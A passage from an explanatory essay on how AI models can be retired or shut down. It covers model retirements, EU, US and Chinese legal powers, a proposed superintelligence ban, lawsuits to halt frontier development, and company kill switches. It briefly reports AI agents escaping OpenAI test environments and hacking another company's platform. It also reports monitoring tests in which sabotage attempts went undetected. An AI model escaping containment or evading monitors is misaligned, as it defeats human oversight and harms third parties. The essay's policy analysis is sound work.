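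GPT-4o's second retirement also shows that time can make removal easier. Six months after the first retirement, most users had moved to newer models. A model becomes harder to remove as people build habits and software around it, but this can reverse when they leave for something better. The Post Office had no replacement to move to, so it only became more dependent on Horizon.

A substitute also has to replace the part of the service that users care about. Some people preferred GPT-4o's manner to that of the newer GPT-5, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4o for good only after it had worked on the personality of its newer models. Opus 4.8 was good enough for most of Fable 5's customers because they had been using it, or something similar, a few days before. Another company's chatbot might write as well as Character.AI's, but it would not have users' characters or chat histories.

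Anthropic and OpenAI could both restore their models quickly because they still had the weights. A mistaken precautionary shutdown does less harm when the developer can reverse it. But users who expect a model to return may put off moving to another one, as some Pentagon staff did, and this can weaken the shutdown. None of these cases involved deleting the weights, so they provide no evidence about how hard it would be to get rid of a model permanently.

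Three cases are too few to separate the effects of age, substitutes and who gave the order, because all three factors varied at once. None of the cases involved a hospital or government office that had no other way to do its work. They are also the cases that made the news. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but explained only GPT-4o's retirement at length. A better test would cover every retired model, including those hardly anyone missed, and record how long people had used each one, how many still did, how much notice they got and whether the developer brought it back.

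## Who can order an AI system shut down

No government, court or company has the legal power to shut down an AI system everywhere. Several governments can make a company stop offering a model in their territory, and American regulators have made companies delete models. A developer can switch off the copies it runs.

| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI systems | National regulators | Danger to health, safety or basic rights | Supply and use in Europe |
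| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Broken rules or a serious Europe-wide risk | Supply and use in Europe |
| US export controls | Federal government | National security | Access by foreigners |
| US purchasing rules | President, agencies and states | Security concerns | The government's own use |
| US deletion orders | Regulators and judges | Illegally obtained training data | The company's copies of the model |
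| Chinese rules on generative AI | Internet regulators | Serious or uncorrected violations | Services offered to the Chinese public |

### Withdrawal and recall in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a *withdrawal* stops a company from supplying a system to anyone new, and a *recall* takes back or disables systems that customers already have. A national regulator can order either one if a system breaks the Act and endangers people's health, safety or basic rights. The company then has at most 15 working days (about three weeks) to comply. The disability office described earlier needed 211 days to replace its model, so a recall could leave its staff deciding claims by hand for about six months.

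The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, and might be tempted to pay it if it earned much more than that in Europe. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

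The clearest European example of a shutdown order came in March 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator used an older law on personal data to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy information and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools to bypass internet blocks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so a ban today would probably disrupt more work.

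### American and Chinese powers

The US government can use export controls to cut off foreigners' access to a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But a developer that can check its users' citizenship could keep serving Americans, so export controls are an unreliable way to stop a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

Purchasing bans are even narrower. Trump's order removed Claude from government work, and courts have since split over the legal basis for treating Anthropic as a risk. Private customers could keep using the model throughout. States can also ban AI systems from their own devices, as Texas did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

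American regulators can also have a model deleted if a company trained it on data it had no right to use. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on customers' photos. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. These were small models with a narrow purpose, but in its 2023 copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles.

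Deletion goes further than any other existing power, but it depends on how the training data was obtained, not on how dangerous the model is. A judge could order a company to delete a harmless model trained on stolen photos, but could not use this power against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

China's rules on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked. In June 2025 China's internet regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse. That number includes small apps, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a leading developer. The rules also don't cover systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

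### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to create a much stronger power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

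The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The bill would therefore allow the government to delete a model's weights and close its developer on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

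Supporters argue that the companies have already accepted the principle. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they couldn't make their technology safe. Some employees of leading developers have endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

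Critics say the bill could outlaw AI that people already use. It would ban possession of any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out, the sponsors have said that today's models can do this. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

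This is a good objection to the wording. A pause on development would leave existing services running, but a ban on possession could force companies to switch them off. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention a wind-down for hospitals or offices that use them. Congress could fix much of this with a narrower definition and a transition period. The AI researcher Gary Marcus would be harder to satisfy. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The sponsors also want international agreements, though their ban apparently wouldn't wait for them.

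The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On December 2, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026).

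A Democratic majority alone won't be enough to pass the bill, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

Two other bills are less drastic. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. At the minimum, a year of fines would total $365 million, less than 2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. This would slow the growth of AI but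 leave existing systems running.

### What AI companies spend on politics

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders blames the lack of action partly on "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying by technology companies. Lobbying itself accounts for only a small part of such a sum. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI had spent $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its business with the government, including social media.

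Campaign groups have much more money. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided over regulation, but Anthropic's support for safeguards doesn't mean it would support a ban on its own products.

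The side with more money doesn't always win. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to Giella. But people who vote against a data center near their homes may not want Congress to shut down a chatbot they use.

### Asking judges to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They sued under California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself.

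The nonprofits must first show that they suffered a loss themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so this may be one of the easier steps.

The nonprofits' case relies on recent incidents and on the companies' warnings. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This statement helps the nonprofits because judges usually order a company to stop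 something when money couldn't repair the harm.

Such an order would still be remarkable from one state judge, who would have to decide which models are too advanced and then supervise research at five companies. Federal judges have been unwilling even to split up Google. The companies could also argue that Congress should decide. As of November 13, none of them had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

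State governments have filed similar requests. On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a Highlands County court to halt development at OpenAI (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). He wants to bar new models unless the company accepts outside oversight. His motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, asking judges to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values.

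After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the July incident had already given the company a reason to stop.

AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say the agreement illegally restrained competition. If judges accept this, each company could still pause on its own, but a joint pause would probably need a law allowing it.

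### Emergency stops inside AI companies

Lawsuits and legislation take months or years, so in an emergency the first decision would probably fall to a developer's own staff. OpenAI changed its procedures after the July incident, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove the danger before stopping the agent. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

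Anthropic also uses AI to watch for sabotage, delay risky actions and alert people. Tests reported with Claude Opus 4.6 covered 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at each. The monitoring missed every attempt at 20 of the attacks and caught every attempt at only eight. Newer monitoring may be better, but people can't use an emergency stop against an attack they haven't noticed.

Customers can have their own switch for shutting down an AI system. The software company Salesforce sells one that lets a business halt a single AI agent or everything on its account. The switch cuts off the agent's access to other systems, so the business can stop it without the developer's help.

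To shut down an AI system, governments mostly have to order the company to do it and wait for the company to obey. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid license, so that whoever issued the licenses could cut off a system's computing power. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes emergency procedures for governments, including five-minute drills every six months in which all advanced AI services stop. These drills would test whether companies can turn their systems off, but testing whether a hospital could manage without AI for a month would take a much longer exercise.

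### Copies, borders and rivals

None of these powers can recall weights that a developer has already published, though the EU could order the developer to stop distributing them. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring large developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but this requirement also covered only copies under the developer's control, and the governor vetoed the bill. Regulators could still act against cloud companies that run a published model for millions of people, since a data center is hard to hide, but they would be much less likely to find someone running a small model at home.

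A company can also move to another jurisdiction. Standard Oil regrouped in New Jersey by exchanging shares, without moving its refineries. An AI developer that left the United States would have to find enough chips abroad and persuade its researchers to move, which would be slower and easier for the government to obstruct. Users can get around a country's block on a chatbot more easily, since they may be able to reach it through a connection in another country.

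Competitors can replace a model that one developer withdraws. OpenAI's spokesman made a similar point when he told Florida that AI policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". Even if the nonprofits won their November lawsuit completely, it would bind only the companies they sued, and Chinese developers could continue. Sanders and Casar's bill would cover every American developer, but it also depends on other countries agreeing to similar limits.

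### Should a leading developer close itself?

The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that one leading developer close voluntarily and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Developers who worry about safety often object that someone else would then build the dangerous AI, but the essay argues that the closure would change what others do. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business over the risk of human extinction, governments would find the danger much harder to dismiss, and other developers might believe that a joint slowdown was possible.

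Some developers have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites statements to this effect by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But the threshold model used earlier for Andersen's clients shows why one closure might not lead the others to stop. Suppose there are four developers, and each would stop only after the other three had. If one closes, the other three carry on. But if one of those three would stop after a single closure, and another after two, all four would stop.

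Readers of the essay raised other objections. A competitor could advertise the closure as proof of how powerful AI had become and claim to have a safer method. The public might think the company was making excuses because it was losing the race. Shareholders might sue, employees might join rivals, and the government might demand the weights for national security. The most careful developer would also stop doing safety research. The essay suggests that the company could instead spend its remaining money on safety and international coordination.

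The argument that closure would persuade governments is plausible because a company gives up far more by closing than by signing a warning. But it is untested, and Congress has not passed a ban despite warnings from the heads of several AI companies. OpenAI's pause in September sent a similar but much weaker signal, and the superintelligence bill still hadn't left committee by December. However, a pause that a company can end at any time is weak evidence about what a permanent closure would do.

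Readers have also suggested that a developer could stop training more powerful models but keep running the ones it has. Users would keep a service they rely on, and the company could pay for safety research out of its revenue. The signal would be weaker, though, because the company would still make money from AI, and a new chief executive could start training again.
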